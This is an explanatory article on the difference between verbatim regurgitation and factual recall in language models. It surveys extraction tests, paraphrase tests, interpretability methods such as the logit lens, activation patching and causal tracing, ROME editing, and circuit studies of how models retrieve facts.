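# Verbatim Regurgitation and Factual Recall in Language Models

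## What is the difference between reciting a text and recalling a fact?

A language model is a program that continues text. It learns to do this through training, which adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that it better predicts each next word in a very large collection of writing. The weights retain some passages in enough detail for the model to reproduce them word for word. The model can also state facts it learned in training, often in sentences that appear nowhere in the collection. Researchers use the word "memorisation" for both abilities, although the two may work differently inside the model.

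Four prompts show the range:

- "Four score and seven years ago our fathers brought forth on this continent," which Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address continues with "a new nation, conceived in Liberty"
- "There's no use crying over spilt", which wants "milk"
- "The capital of France is", which wants "Paris"
- "Which city is the capital of France?", which also wants "Paris"

Lincoln's sentence has one correct continuation because he wrote it that way. "Paris" is correct because it is the capital of France, and it stays correct however the question is worded. The saying about spilt milk is harder to classify because English speakers have fixed its wording, but the whole text is only a few words long.

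### How a model produces the next word

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, chunks that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every entry in that vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of single steps:

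P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The model processes all four prompts with this same procedure. Any difference between recitation and recall must lie in the arithmetic that turns a prompt into probabilities, because the model has no separate command for quoting and no file of speeches to open.

The usual design for that arithmetic is the transformer. It first gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A series of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model) then processes these vectors, and each layer adds something to them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at a token's position the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

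A layer makes its additions in two steps. Attention heads come first. A head gives each position up to the current one a weight, collects information from the heavily weighted ones and adds it to the stream at the current position. Then comes the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"; some papers write "feed-forward network"), which transforms the vector at one position without looking at any other. Leaving out some rescaling, layer *l* computes:

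x(mid) = x(*l*−1) + attention over all positions so far

x(*l*) = x(mid) + MLP(x(mid))

Researchers often describe the MLP layer as a store of associations. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain how this fits the layer's formula in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Each neuron has a key, which is a pattern the incoming vector may match, and a value, which is another vector. The layer weights each value by how strongly the incoming vector matches its key, then adds the sum of the weighted values to the stream. After the last layer, another matrix turns the stream at the final position into a score for every token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

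For "The capital of France is", the model predicts the next word from the residual stream at "is". That stream starts as a vector for the word "is" only, so any information about France has to arrive through attention heads, the only components that move information between positions. The Gettysburg prompt also needs heads to bring in information from earlier words, and both prompts pass through every MLP layer. If recitation and recall take different routes, the difference is therefore in which heads and MLP layers contribute to the prediction, and in what order.

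### Two definitions and a test

Recitation is the reproduction of a stretch of training text word for word, or nearly so. Researchers look for it with an extraction test. In *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) describe the standard form. Researchers split a passage from the training data in two and give the model the first part, called the prefix. The model continues it by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so the same prefix yields the same output every time. The researchers then compare the output with the true continuation. The prefix and continuation are usually 50 tokens each, and 50 tokens of output is about the least that the field accepts as evidence, though some studies use fewer. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024)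 counted a sequence as memorised if a prefix of at most 32 tokens was enough to produce the next 32.

The "nearly so" matters in practice because a strict test can fail on a single punctuation mark. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Llama 1 13B, an early open model from Meta, and a sentence from *The Great Gatsby*. The model's greedy continuation matches the novel except that it ends with an ellipsis instead of a full stop. A strict test scores this as a failure, which seems unreasonable, since the exact text was almost as probable as the version with the ellipsis (0.143 against 0.148). Cooper and colleagues therefore also count near matches, and they measure how probable the continuation is instead of only whether it matches. Other definitions add a condition on rarity. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes k-eidetic memorisation, which applies to a string that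 a prompt can draw out even though it appears in no more than k training examples, so a widely copied text such as the Gettysburg Address would qualify only if k were very large.

Factual recall, unlike recitation, is defined over triples of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). A model recalls a fact if it produces the object when given the subject and relation. The answer must come from the model's weights, not from a document in the prompt, and its wording need not match any training text.

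These definitions imply a simple test, which is to paraphrase the prompt. Recall should survive paraphrase, whereas recitation depends on a particular wording. If Lincoln's opening is changed to "Eighty-seven years ago our ancestors founded", there is no longer any reason that "conceived in Liberty" should follow. The statement about France can be rephrased as a question, and the answer is still Paris.

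Real models pass the paraphrase test only in part. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) kept the fact and the question fixed and changed only the subject's name, so that a question about Pelé became one about Edson Arantes do Nascimento. In a first check, Pythia-12B, an open research model from 2023, answered 23.7% of such pairs inconsistently. Across 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, small spelling changes did little harm, while aliases and initialisms (NYT for *The New York Times*) did much more. Accuracy also rose with how often the training text mentions the entity under any name, often beyond the effect of the particular name in the question, which suggests that the models don't store each fact as a separate string for each name. This evidence is a correlation, but it fits the researchers' conclusion that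 factual memory is only partly tied to surface form.

Models can sometimes recite a text even when the context changes. Huang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models reproduced memorised text in contexts unlike those of training. Paraphrasing the prompt therefore distinguishes recitation from factual recall in clear cases, but in others the difference is a matter of degree.

A set phrase is a short fixed expression, such as an idiom or a famous quotation, whose last word follows from the whole phrase. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) set two conditions for a prompt whose correct completion very probably draws on memory. The last word must be the only correct one in any context, and it must follow only from the entire prompt. "Crying over spilt" meets both conditions because general knowledge of English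 would allow wine, water or juice, and no part of the phrase on its own suggests milk. "It's raining cats and" fails because a model could get from "cats" to "dogs" without having seen the idiom.

### What researchers call memorisation

Set phrases also show how loosely the literature uses its main word. Huang and colleagues keep fixed expressions apart from verbatim memorisation, as they do facts. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, count "the cat's out of the bag" as verbatim memorisation at its shortest, with excerpts of several paragraphs at the other end. Their paper presents a collection of invented documents, with questions about them, and it works with three definitions:

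- **Verbatim memorisation:** the model reproduces a continuous run of training tokens perfectly.
- **Factual memorisation:** the output has the same meaning and factual content as some training text, but completely different wording.
- **Stylistic memorisation:** the output resembles a training text in its surface, such as its formatting or its pet phrases, but has different content.

A model that began a bakery's advertisement with "Two score and five years ago our founders brought forth on this street" would be showing stylistic memorisation of Lincoln. Verbatim, factual and stylistic memorisation can occur together, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that models very often learn a fact or a style without memorising any document that contains it. Taken literally, the definitions would count "The capital of France is Paris" as verbatim memorisation, since that sentence is surely in the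 training data. The paper avoids this problem by measuring factual memorisation with questions about facts that appeared in the model's training data only inside documents.

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, an essay for copyright lawyers, define these terms differently. They say a model has memorised a piece of training data if anyone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model, by any means. Regurgitation occurs when the model generates such a copy, whatever the user intended. Extraction is regurgitation that a user set out to cause. Memorisation is thus a property of the trained model, which the essay places at the "back end", while regurgitation and extraction happen at the "front end", in response to a particular prompt. The essay compares this with Google Books, whose database holds complete scans, including snippets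 and pages that are permanently withheld from searchers.

In these terms, recitation is regurgitation, a front-end behaviour. A failed extraction test therefore shows only that the prompt used did not elicit the text, which may still be in the weights. A model may likewise store a fact that a particular question fails to elicit, as the Pelé questions suggest.

### Cases that resist sorting

"In 1492 Columbus sailed the ocean blue" is a line of verse that also states the date of an event. A model that completes "In 1492 Columbus sailed the ocean" with "blue" is reciting. One that answers "1492" when asked for the year of the voyage is recalling a fact, though it may have learned that fact from the rhyme. Because the date comes first in the verse, predicting it from left to right gives practice in going from 1492 to Columbus, while the question requires going from Columbus to 1492. Even reciting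 the line may need little memory. Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, distinguishes rote memorisation, as with the first ten digits of pi, from reconstruction, as when someone learning rhyming lyrics may need only a few keywords by rote because the context more or less determines the rest. Potts adds a semantic kind, such as learning the names of all the bones in the body, where the aim is to learn the content and the strings are only the means.

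A telephone number has no more pattern than the digits of pi, so a model can hardly produce one except by rote. But it is also the object of a factual triple (restaurant, telephone number, digits). The question can be worded in many ways, and the correct answer is always the same exact string. The literature is also split on this case. Cooper and Grimmelmann mention social security numbers as an example of "isolated facts", which they list separately from complete training examples. Privacy researchers, however, test for recitation by planting such numbers in training data and checking whether the model generates the string.

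A model that has seen a fact in only one stock sentence may fail to recall it when the request is worded differently. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught a small Pythia model made-up capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". The model completed that sentence almost perfectly, but it scored 0.0% when the request form (the wording used to ask for a fact) was a list entry, "- Capital of X:". A second copy, which had earlier seen other facts in five request forms, learned the new capitals from the same sentences and scored 97.7% on the list entries. The sentences were evidently enough to teach the facts, so the first copy, which seemed only to recite, lacked a way to retrieve them. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a milder failure in larger models, Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters.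 Drilling them on a repeated fact sentence kept their answers to paraphrased questions accurate, but did not consistently improve their answers to questions that required applying the fact or combining it with others.

### One memory system or two routes

One hypothesis is that a transformer has a single memory system and uses it to different degrees. The same heads and MLP layers would produce both the Gettysburg Address and the capital of France, and recitation would happen when the prompt is long and exact and training has made one continuation far more probable than the rest. Potts leans toward this view, treating verbatim memorisation as the extreme case of something that pervades how models process text, though he offers this as a heuristic. The rival hypothesis is that recitation and factual recall use different components, or the same components in a different order. Mixed cases such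 as the Columbus rhyme don't decide between the two hypotheses, because a single system would naturally produce them, and a model with two separate mechanisms could use both.

Huang and colleagues describe a related but separate dispute over whether models have particular weights or mechanisms just for recited text, or rebuild it from the features they use for language in general. Their experiments, on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, favour rebuilding. Even if that is right, the question of routes stays open, because recitation could still rely on different parts of the general machinery than factual recall does.

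A 50-token prefix and a five-word request would produce different activity inside a network even if one memory served both, so different activity isn't enough to show that recitation and factual recall use separate systems. Researchers get stronger evidence by switching off a component and seeing which ability suffers. If disabling one component damaged only recitation and disabling another damaged only factual recall, it would be hard to argue that a single system handles both. These experiments require access to a model's weights, so most of the evidence comes from open models such as GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Pythia, Llama 2 and OLMo-2, which are all small or old compared with the leading models of late 2026.

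## How can prompts and measurements tell one kind of memory from the other?

When a model's weights are open, researchers can record every vector it computes while processing a prompt and overwrite any of them partway through. One short prompt, "The capital of France is", can illustrate the main techniques.

### Reading a middle layer with the logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's final step, from residual stream to next-word probabilities, at an earlier layer. To read layer 12, a researcher takes the vector x(12) at "is" and computes:

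s = W · norm(x(12))

p(token i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here norm is the model's final rescaling, W is the matrix that gives every token a score, and the second line is the softmax function. Doing this at each layer shows where "Paris" first ranks highest. The lens also works at positions other than the last. In a demonstration in *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the lens was applied at layer 20 to the vector at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and it ranked "France" first and "Paris" third.

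A high rank for "Paris" means that the vector already points toward the answer. It doesn't show that later layers use that information, so *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) treats such readings as evidence about what the vector represents, not about what causes the model's output, and pairs them with interventions.

A low rank is also weak evidence that the information is missing, because middle layers may encode it in a form that the final matrix can't decode. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) got no sensible predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 with the final matrix alone. In two other models, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input word. Their tuned lens adds a trained linear correction for each layer and gives much more reliable readings. However, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*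 (2025) finds that frequent tokens dominate the early layers even through the tuned lens. This can bias comparisons between kinds of memory, since "milk" could surface earlier than "Ouagadougou" simply because it is a more common word.

### Swapping states between runs

Activation patching tests for causes by copying an internal state from one run of the model into another. The researcher first runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves its internal vectors. The researcher then runs it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The capital of Italy is", which should produce "Rome". A third run repeats the Italy prompt but replaces the vector at one position and layer with the one saved from the France run. If the prediction moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", that vector carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating the swap at every position and layer produces a map of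 where it changes the prediction.

Causal tracing is a version that needs only one prompt. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, set it out in three steps:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The capital of France is", and the researcher saves its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the starting vector of "France", so that the model loses track of the subject.
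3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts one clean state back.

Two differences in probability summarise the result:

total effect = P(Paris, clean) − P(Paris, corrupted)

indirect effect of a state = P(Paris, restored) − P(Paris, corrupted)

In one real case, the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and noise cut this to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one state brought the probability back to 0.301, the indirect effect of that state would be 0.300. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), Meng and colleagues found that the total effect averaged only 18.6 percentage points, of which restoring the layer-15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7.

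Restoring a clean state in a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to bring the answer back, while copying a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether the clean state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use an imaginary circuit for the set phrase "Nobel Peace Prize" to show why the two tests can give different results. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Suppose random words replace both "Nobel" and "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. An experimenter who only restored states would therefore miss the head, even though corrupting either the head or the neuron in a clean run stops the model from completing the phrase.

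The way researchers corrupt the prompt also affects how important a layer appears. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with word swaps on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL and found that the peak in the middle MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training. Restoring several neighbouring layers at once, as Meng and colleagues did for MLP layers, typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the averaging and found a less stable pattern than the original paper reported.

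Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping France for Italy reveals the components that handle the country, but misses any that favour city names in general, because the answer to both prompts is a city. Finding the components that handle the relation would require a corrupted prompt such as "The currency of France is".

Recitation has no such obvious word to swap. For *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) therefore took Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo 125M reproduces perfectly and shortened each prefix until the model's continuation diverged from the original. They then built two prompts that differ at the point of divergence. One adds the next word of the original text ("is a Pakistani field", which leads to "hockey"), and the other adds the word the model prefers ("is a Pakistani politician").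 The pair contrasts continuing the memorised text with departing from it. However, "field" and "politician" also differ in meaning, so a component that merely responds to sports vocabulary could appear important too.

### Cutting connections and removing components

Attention knockout blocks information from moving between two chosen positions. An attention head computes a score for each earlier position and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) set the score for a chosen connection to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. In the example, they would stop "is" from collecting anything from "France" in a band of neighbouring layers, then measure how far the probability of "Paris" falls. Knockout complements causal tracing, which finds states that contain useful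 information, by finding the layers at which that information travels.

A large fall shows that the prediction relied on that connection in those layers. A small fall is ambiguous because, if the researcher blocks only layers 20 to 28, the information may already have reached "is" at layer 10. In longer prompts, the information can also travel through a word in between.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zeros or with its average output over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. If ablating an MLP layer lowers the probability of "Paris", the layer contributes to that prediction, though perhaps only by helping to process English. If the probability doesn't change, the layer may still matter in normal use, because other components can compensate for its loss.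 Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of what an ablated one had contributed.

### Finding circuits with an approximation

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. A researcher using patching to find one would have to test every connection in turn, and each test requires another run of the model for every pair of prompts. Even GPT-Neo 125M, a very small model, has about 32,500 connections, judging by the percentages that Lasy and colleagues report.

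Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, run the model on both prompts, then make one backward pass, which computes how steeply the result would change with each internal value. For a connection whose value is a:

estimated effect = (a(corrupted) − a(clean)) · slope of the result with respect to a

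The researchers then keep the highest-scoring connections. The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant between the clean value and the corrupted one, but in a real network it often changes. Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with true patching on a small model and found a weak match (R² = 0.27), although the method still recovered known circuits well. The estimate fails, for example, when the slope is nearly zero at the starting point but a full swap would have a large effect. A variant called EAP-IG, which *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes, reduces this error by averaging the slope over several points between the two inputs. Lasy and colleagues, who used EAP-IG, note that it also only approximates patching.

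Attribution patching estimates seem to be especially inaccurate on factual prompts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the full range of effects. On factual prompts, the error was 42% to 69% across five models of up to 9 billion parameters. On two tasks that depend more on the prompt than on stored facts, it was 7% to 44%. Their correction reduced the error on factual prompts only to between 32% and 64%. A study that used attribution to compare a recitation circuit with a recall circuit could therefore find a difference that comes partly from errors in the estimates.

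Even accurate scores for single components don't guarantee a working circuit, as *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) points out, because components can interact. Researchers check a circuit by corrupting everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour survives:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

Lasy and colleagues required at least 0.85, and random sets of connections scored close to zero.

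Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that locating a fact in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, did little to show where to edit it. For each of 652 facts, they ran causal tracing, which shows which states matter in a given run, then changed the weights of one MLP layer so that the model would give a false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing result explained another 0.1%. One plausible reason is that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a new value written at one layer can outweigh information supplied at another.

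### Contrasting the prompts

These techniques can compare recitation with factual recall only if the prompts differ in the right way. The seven types of prompt are ordered so that each row makes one main change to the row above.

| Prompt type | Example | Expected continuation | What the pair with the row above isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered quotation | "Four score and seven years ago our mothers set up on this continent," | None fixed | (starting point) |
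| Continued passage | "Four score and seven years ago our fathers brought forth on this continent," | "a new nation, conceived in Liberty" | Dependence on the exact wording |
| Set phrase | "There's no use crying over spilt" | "milk" | Length of the memorised text |
| Fact in stock wording | "The capital of France is" | "Paris" | Dependence on a named subject and a relation |
| Paraphrased fact | "France has its seat of government in the city of" | "Paris" | Familiarity of the wording |
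| Question | "In which city does France have its seat of government?" | "Paris" | Request form |
| Invented name | "In which city does Velmora have its seat of government?" | None correct | Stored information about the subject |

If the model still completes the altered Lincoln quotation with "a new nation, conceived in Liberty", it can reproduce the passage despite changes to the wording. Testing a set phrase instead requires only a one-word answer, so the result can be compared directly with recall of a one-word fact. Haviv and colleagues built their idiom dataset around such phrases.

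Comparing "milk" with "Paris" comes closest to answering the main question, but a model could also produce "Paris" by reciting the stock sentence about France. The paraphrase makes this less likely. The question prompt then changes the form of the request but keeps the fact and most of the words. A model that fails here may have stored the fact but lack a way to retrieve it, as in Jang and colleagues' experiment with invented capitals.

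The question about Velmora, an invented country, measures guessing. If the model confidently names a city, the form of the question alone was enough to produce one, and some of the model's confidence about France may have the same origin. The PRISM prompts separate guesses from recall more systematically.

### What has to match

Even a well-chosen pair of prompts usually differs in more than the kind of memory. Researchers need to match at least five things, or correct for them, before they can attribute a difference to memory:

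- The model's confidence. Softmax is not linear, so raising a token's score by 2 can add 1 percentage point to its probability or 40, depending on the starting point, as Heimersheim and Nanda calculate. One remedy is to compare only prompts with similar clean probabilities, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does when it compares causal traces between two types of model.
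- Frequency in the training data. A famous speech may appear thousands of times and an obscure fact only a few, so a difference between them could reflect how well the model learned each one. The frequency of the answer word matters too, because of the early-layer bias toward common tokens.
- Length of the answer. A 50-token recitation gives the model 50 chances to go wrong, while a one-token answer gives it one.
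- Number of acceptable continuations. Only "milk" fits after "crying over spilt", but "The capital of France is" could also continue with "a" or "located". A model can hold the fact firmly and still give "Paris" a modest probability.
- Presence of a named subject. A fact prompt has a name to corrupt or block, and most idioms have none. A path from the name to the final word might therefore reflect how models handle names in general. Recited passages that also depend on a name make a better comparison.

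Few studies can match all five at once. When one remains unmatched, a difference inside the model has at least two possible explanations.

### Why harm to one ability is not enough

Suppose researchers ablate two components, A and B, and test recitation and factual recall each time. As a control, they also ablate randomly chosen components of the same size. The numbers in this table are invented:

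| Ablation | Recitation (50 tokens, all correct) | Factual recall (1 token) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 78% |
| Component A | 28% | 76% |
| Component B | 75% | 40% |
| Random components | 74% | 77% |

Removing component A lowers recitation by 50 points and recall by only 2, but this result alone doesn't show that A is specific to recitation, because a single shared memory could produce the same numbers. If the model gets each token of a 50-token passage right 99.5% of the time, it completes the passage with probability 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%. If the ablation does slight, general damage that lowers the chance of getting any token right by two percentage points, one-token recall falls from 78% to 76%, but recitation falls to 0.975⁵⁰, or about 28%. Recitation falls further because small errors accumulate over the 50 tokens.

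The result for component B rules out this explanation. If recitation were just the more fragile of two abilities that share one system, damage severe enough to cut recall from 78% to 40% should have ruined it, but recitation barely changes. Each ability survives an ablation that badly harms the other, so no single ranking from fragile to robust can explain both results. This pattern is called a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology, where researchers compare patients with opposite losses. The random ablations also show that removing this much of the network does little damage by itself.

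A double dissociation does not establish what each component does. Component B might store facts, or it might only process names, which appear in these fact prompts but may not appear in the passages. The evidence is stronger if the pattern holds on matched prompts, with different replacement values in the ablation, and on prompts not used to choose the components. Such results would show that the two abilities depend on partly different components, though not necessarily on separate memory stores.

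Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report a real table of this form, comparing factual recall with reasoning. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling the components they had linked to recall lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling those linked to reasoning lowered recall by 3% and reasoning by 14%, while random ablations lowered each ability by 2%. This is the pattern expected if the two abilities rely on different components, but the dataset has only 30 questions of each type. If these figures are percentage points, the two larger drops each amount to four or five answers. The tasks also differ in more than the ability they test, since the reasoning questions include long translation puzzles in unfamiliar languages.

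## How does a model retrieve a fact?

To complete the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model needs both parts of the name, since many people are called Michael and Jordan is also a country. It has to combine the two tokens, retrieve something about the person from its weights and move the result to "of", where it predicts the next word. Experiments on open models, all small or old by the standards of late 2026, suggest that the lookup usually happens at "Jordan", though a model could instead copy the whole name to "of" and look the person up there. Attention only reaches backwards, so the words "plays the sport of" cannot affect which facts the model retrieves at "Jordan".

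### Two places that matter in GPT-2 XL

This picture began with Meng and colleagues' causal tracing experiments on 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Restoring a clean state in a corrupted run helped recover the correct answer at two places. One, unsurprisingly, was the last token of the prompt, in the upper layers. The other was the last token of the subject ("Jordan" in the example), in the middle layers, an effect nobody had reported before.

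To separate the effects of MLP layers and attention, they restored the outputs of only one of the two at a time, across ten neighbouring layers. Adding noise to the subject had cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring MLP outputs around layer 17 at the subject's last token raised it to 15.0%, whereas restoring attention outputs at that token raised it by only 1.6 percentage points. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where restoring its outputs around layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5%. Given Zhang and Nanda's results, this set-up probably exaggerates the MLP peak.

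Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers respond to the subject by adding its properties to the residual stream, and that attention later copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They tested this with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a table that turns keys into values. The key k* is the layer's internal vector at the subject's last token, averaged over several contexts. The value v* is a vector chosen to make the model give a new answer. The edit replaces W with:

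Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it minimises the disturbance to other associations. Across 7,500 invented facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 100.0% of the original prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, the true answer remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing.

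In a smaller experiment relevant to recitation, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, once by applying ROME to a middle MLP layer and once by adjusting the attention weights at layer 33. Both edited models completed the original sentence with "Rome". When prompted with "What is the Eiffel Tower?", the MLP-edited model described it as the symbol of Rome, but the attention-edited model described it as a symbol of France. Meng and colleagues took this as support for the idea that middle MLP layers recall the fact, while late attention turns it into a particular sequence of words.

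The two edits differed in method as well as location, so their results may not reflect a division between recall and recitation. The attention edit used fine-tuning (further training) with a tight limit on how far each weight could move. Elsewhere in the same paper, limited fine-tuning of a single layer reached only 48.7% on paraphrases, so the method could explain the attention edit's failure as well as the location could. Hase and colleagues also found that tracing hardly predicts where edits work, which is another reason not to infer where a fact is stored from where an edit succeeds.

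### Enrichment, relation, extraction

Geva and colleagues studied how the information moves through the model. They tested GPT-2 XL on 1,209 prompts and GPT-J on 1,199, all of which the models answered correctly, though some of those answers may have been guesses. Their experiments suggest that retrieval takes three steps.

1. Early MLP layers enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many attributes of the subject.
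2. Attention brings information about the relation to the last position of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers extract the attribute that fits and add it to the last position.

To measure enrichment, they applied the logit lens at the subject's last token, took the 50 highest-ranked tokens, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In GPT-2 XL, it was only 4.1% for the average of the subject's starting vectors, so the layers must add most of the related information. At layer 40, the vector for "Iron Man" ranked "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark" highly. Cancelling updates from early MLP layers reduced the share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention updates.

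Attention knockout showed the order of the other two steps. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject in earlier layers reduced it by 35% to 45%. Information about the relation seems to reach the last position before information about the subject, whichever comes first in the sentence.

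To study extraction, the researchers used the logit lens to read what each layer added to the last position, and checked whether the top token matched the model's final answer. Attention produced a match in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, and MLP layers did so for 31.3%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector but first in what attention added, so attention was doing more than copying a finished answer. Replacing the enriched subject with its version from an early layer cut the extraction rate by up to half, so extraction depends on enrichment.

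In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of an attention head already mapped a token of the subject to the answer. These mappings spanned 150 heads in GPT-2 XL. The usual summary, that MLP layers store facts and attention moves them, is therefore too simple. Attention also did not produce a match for every prompt, so the three steps describe the typical case, and other routes are possible.

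### One fact about 1,500 athletes

In late 2023, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to trace enrichment to individual neurons. *Fact Finding*, their series of five posts, examines how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They chose 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Names suit this purpose because it usually takes more than one token to identify the person, and the sport is hard to guess from the tokens alone.

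The simplified circuit from the Google DeepMind team runs as follows, with layers numbered from zero:

- In layers 0 and 1, attention heads copy "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". For names of two tokens, this stage is close to adding an entry from a table of first names to an entry from a table of surnames.
- MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the pair into a vector from which a simple linear classifier can read the sport, with about 90% accuracy by layer 6.
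- Later attention heads, above all head 20 in layer 16, move the sport from "Jordan" to "of".

When the researchers replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a three-way classifier derived from that one head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. They could still read the sport fairly accurately when they gave the model only the name. They call the result a multi-token embedding because "Michael Jordan" gets a vector much as if it were a single vocabulary entry.

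This agrees with Geva and colleagues about enrichment but complicates their account of extraction. Nanda and colleagues cite related work in which the extracting heads supplied the athlete's sport even when the prompt was about something else. If so, these heads don't use the relation to select the attribute. Instead, the prompt may raise the scores of all sports while the heads separately raise the score of "basketball", giving the right answer the highest total.

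Early layers seem to focus on nearby words in general. When the Google DeepMind team cut arbitrary texts down to their last five tokens, the final token's vector stayed much closer to its full-text version in early layers than in later ones. This focus was only partial, and weaker for punctuation and common words.

### Why the lookup resisted explanation

The circuit shows where the lookup happens, but not how five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons get from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball". The Google DeepMind team tested two simple mechanisms. In the first, single neurons detect both parts of a name and write the sport directly. But the inputs to the neurons that contributed directly to the sport already depended on the combination of names, so part of the lookup had happened earlier.

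The other mechanism, "hash and lookup", would first turn each name into a distinctive but arbitrary code and then match the code to a sport. If so, a classifier should do no better than chance at reading the sport while the code is forming, but its accuracy improved throughout those layers. The researchers rejected the strict version but thought a looser one might be partly right. They had only 1,500 facts to test against so many neurons, so their data could fit many explanations.

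In the series' fourth post, the Google DeepMind team argue that there may be nothing simpler to find. They distinguish features that apply to many examples and could support a general rule, called macrofeatures, from microfeatures, which pick out one example or a few closely related ones. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone work out Donovan Mitchell's team. In a task of pure memorisation, no available macrofeature helps with the answer, so the useful intermediate states can only be mixtures of individual cases. A neuron might amount to:

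3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …

That formula is a column of a lookup table. Circuit analysis normally explains a computation through intermediate steps that can be interpreted on their own, but the only way to explain this one fully would be to write out the table.

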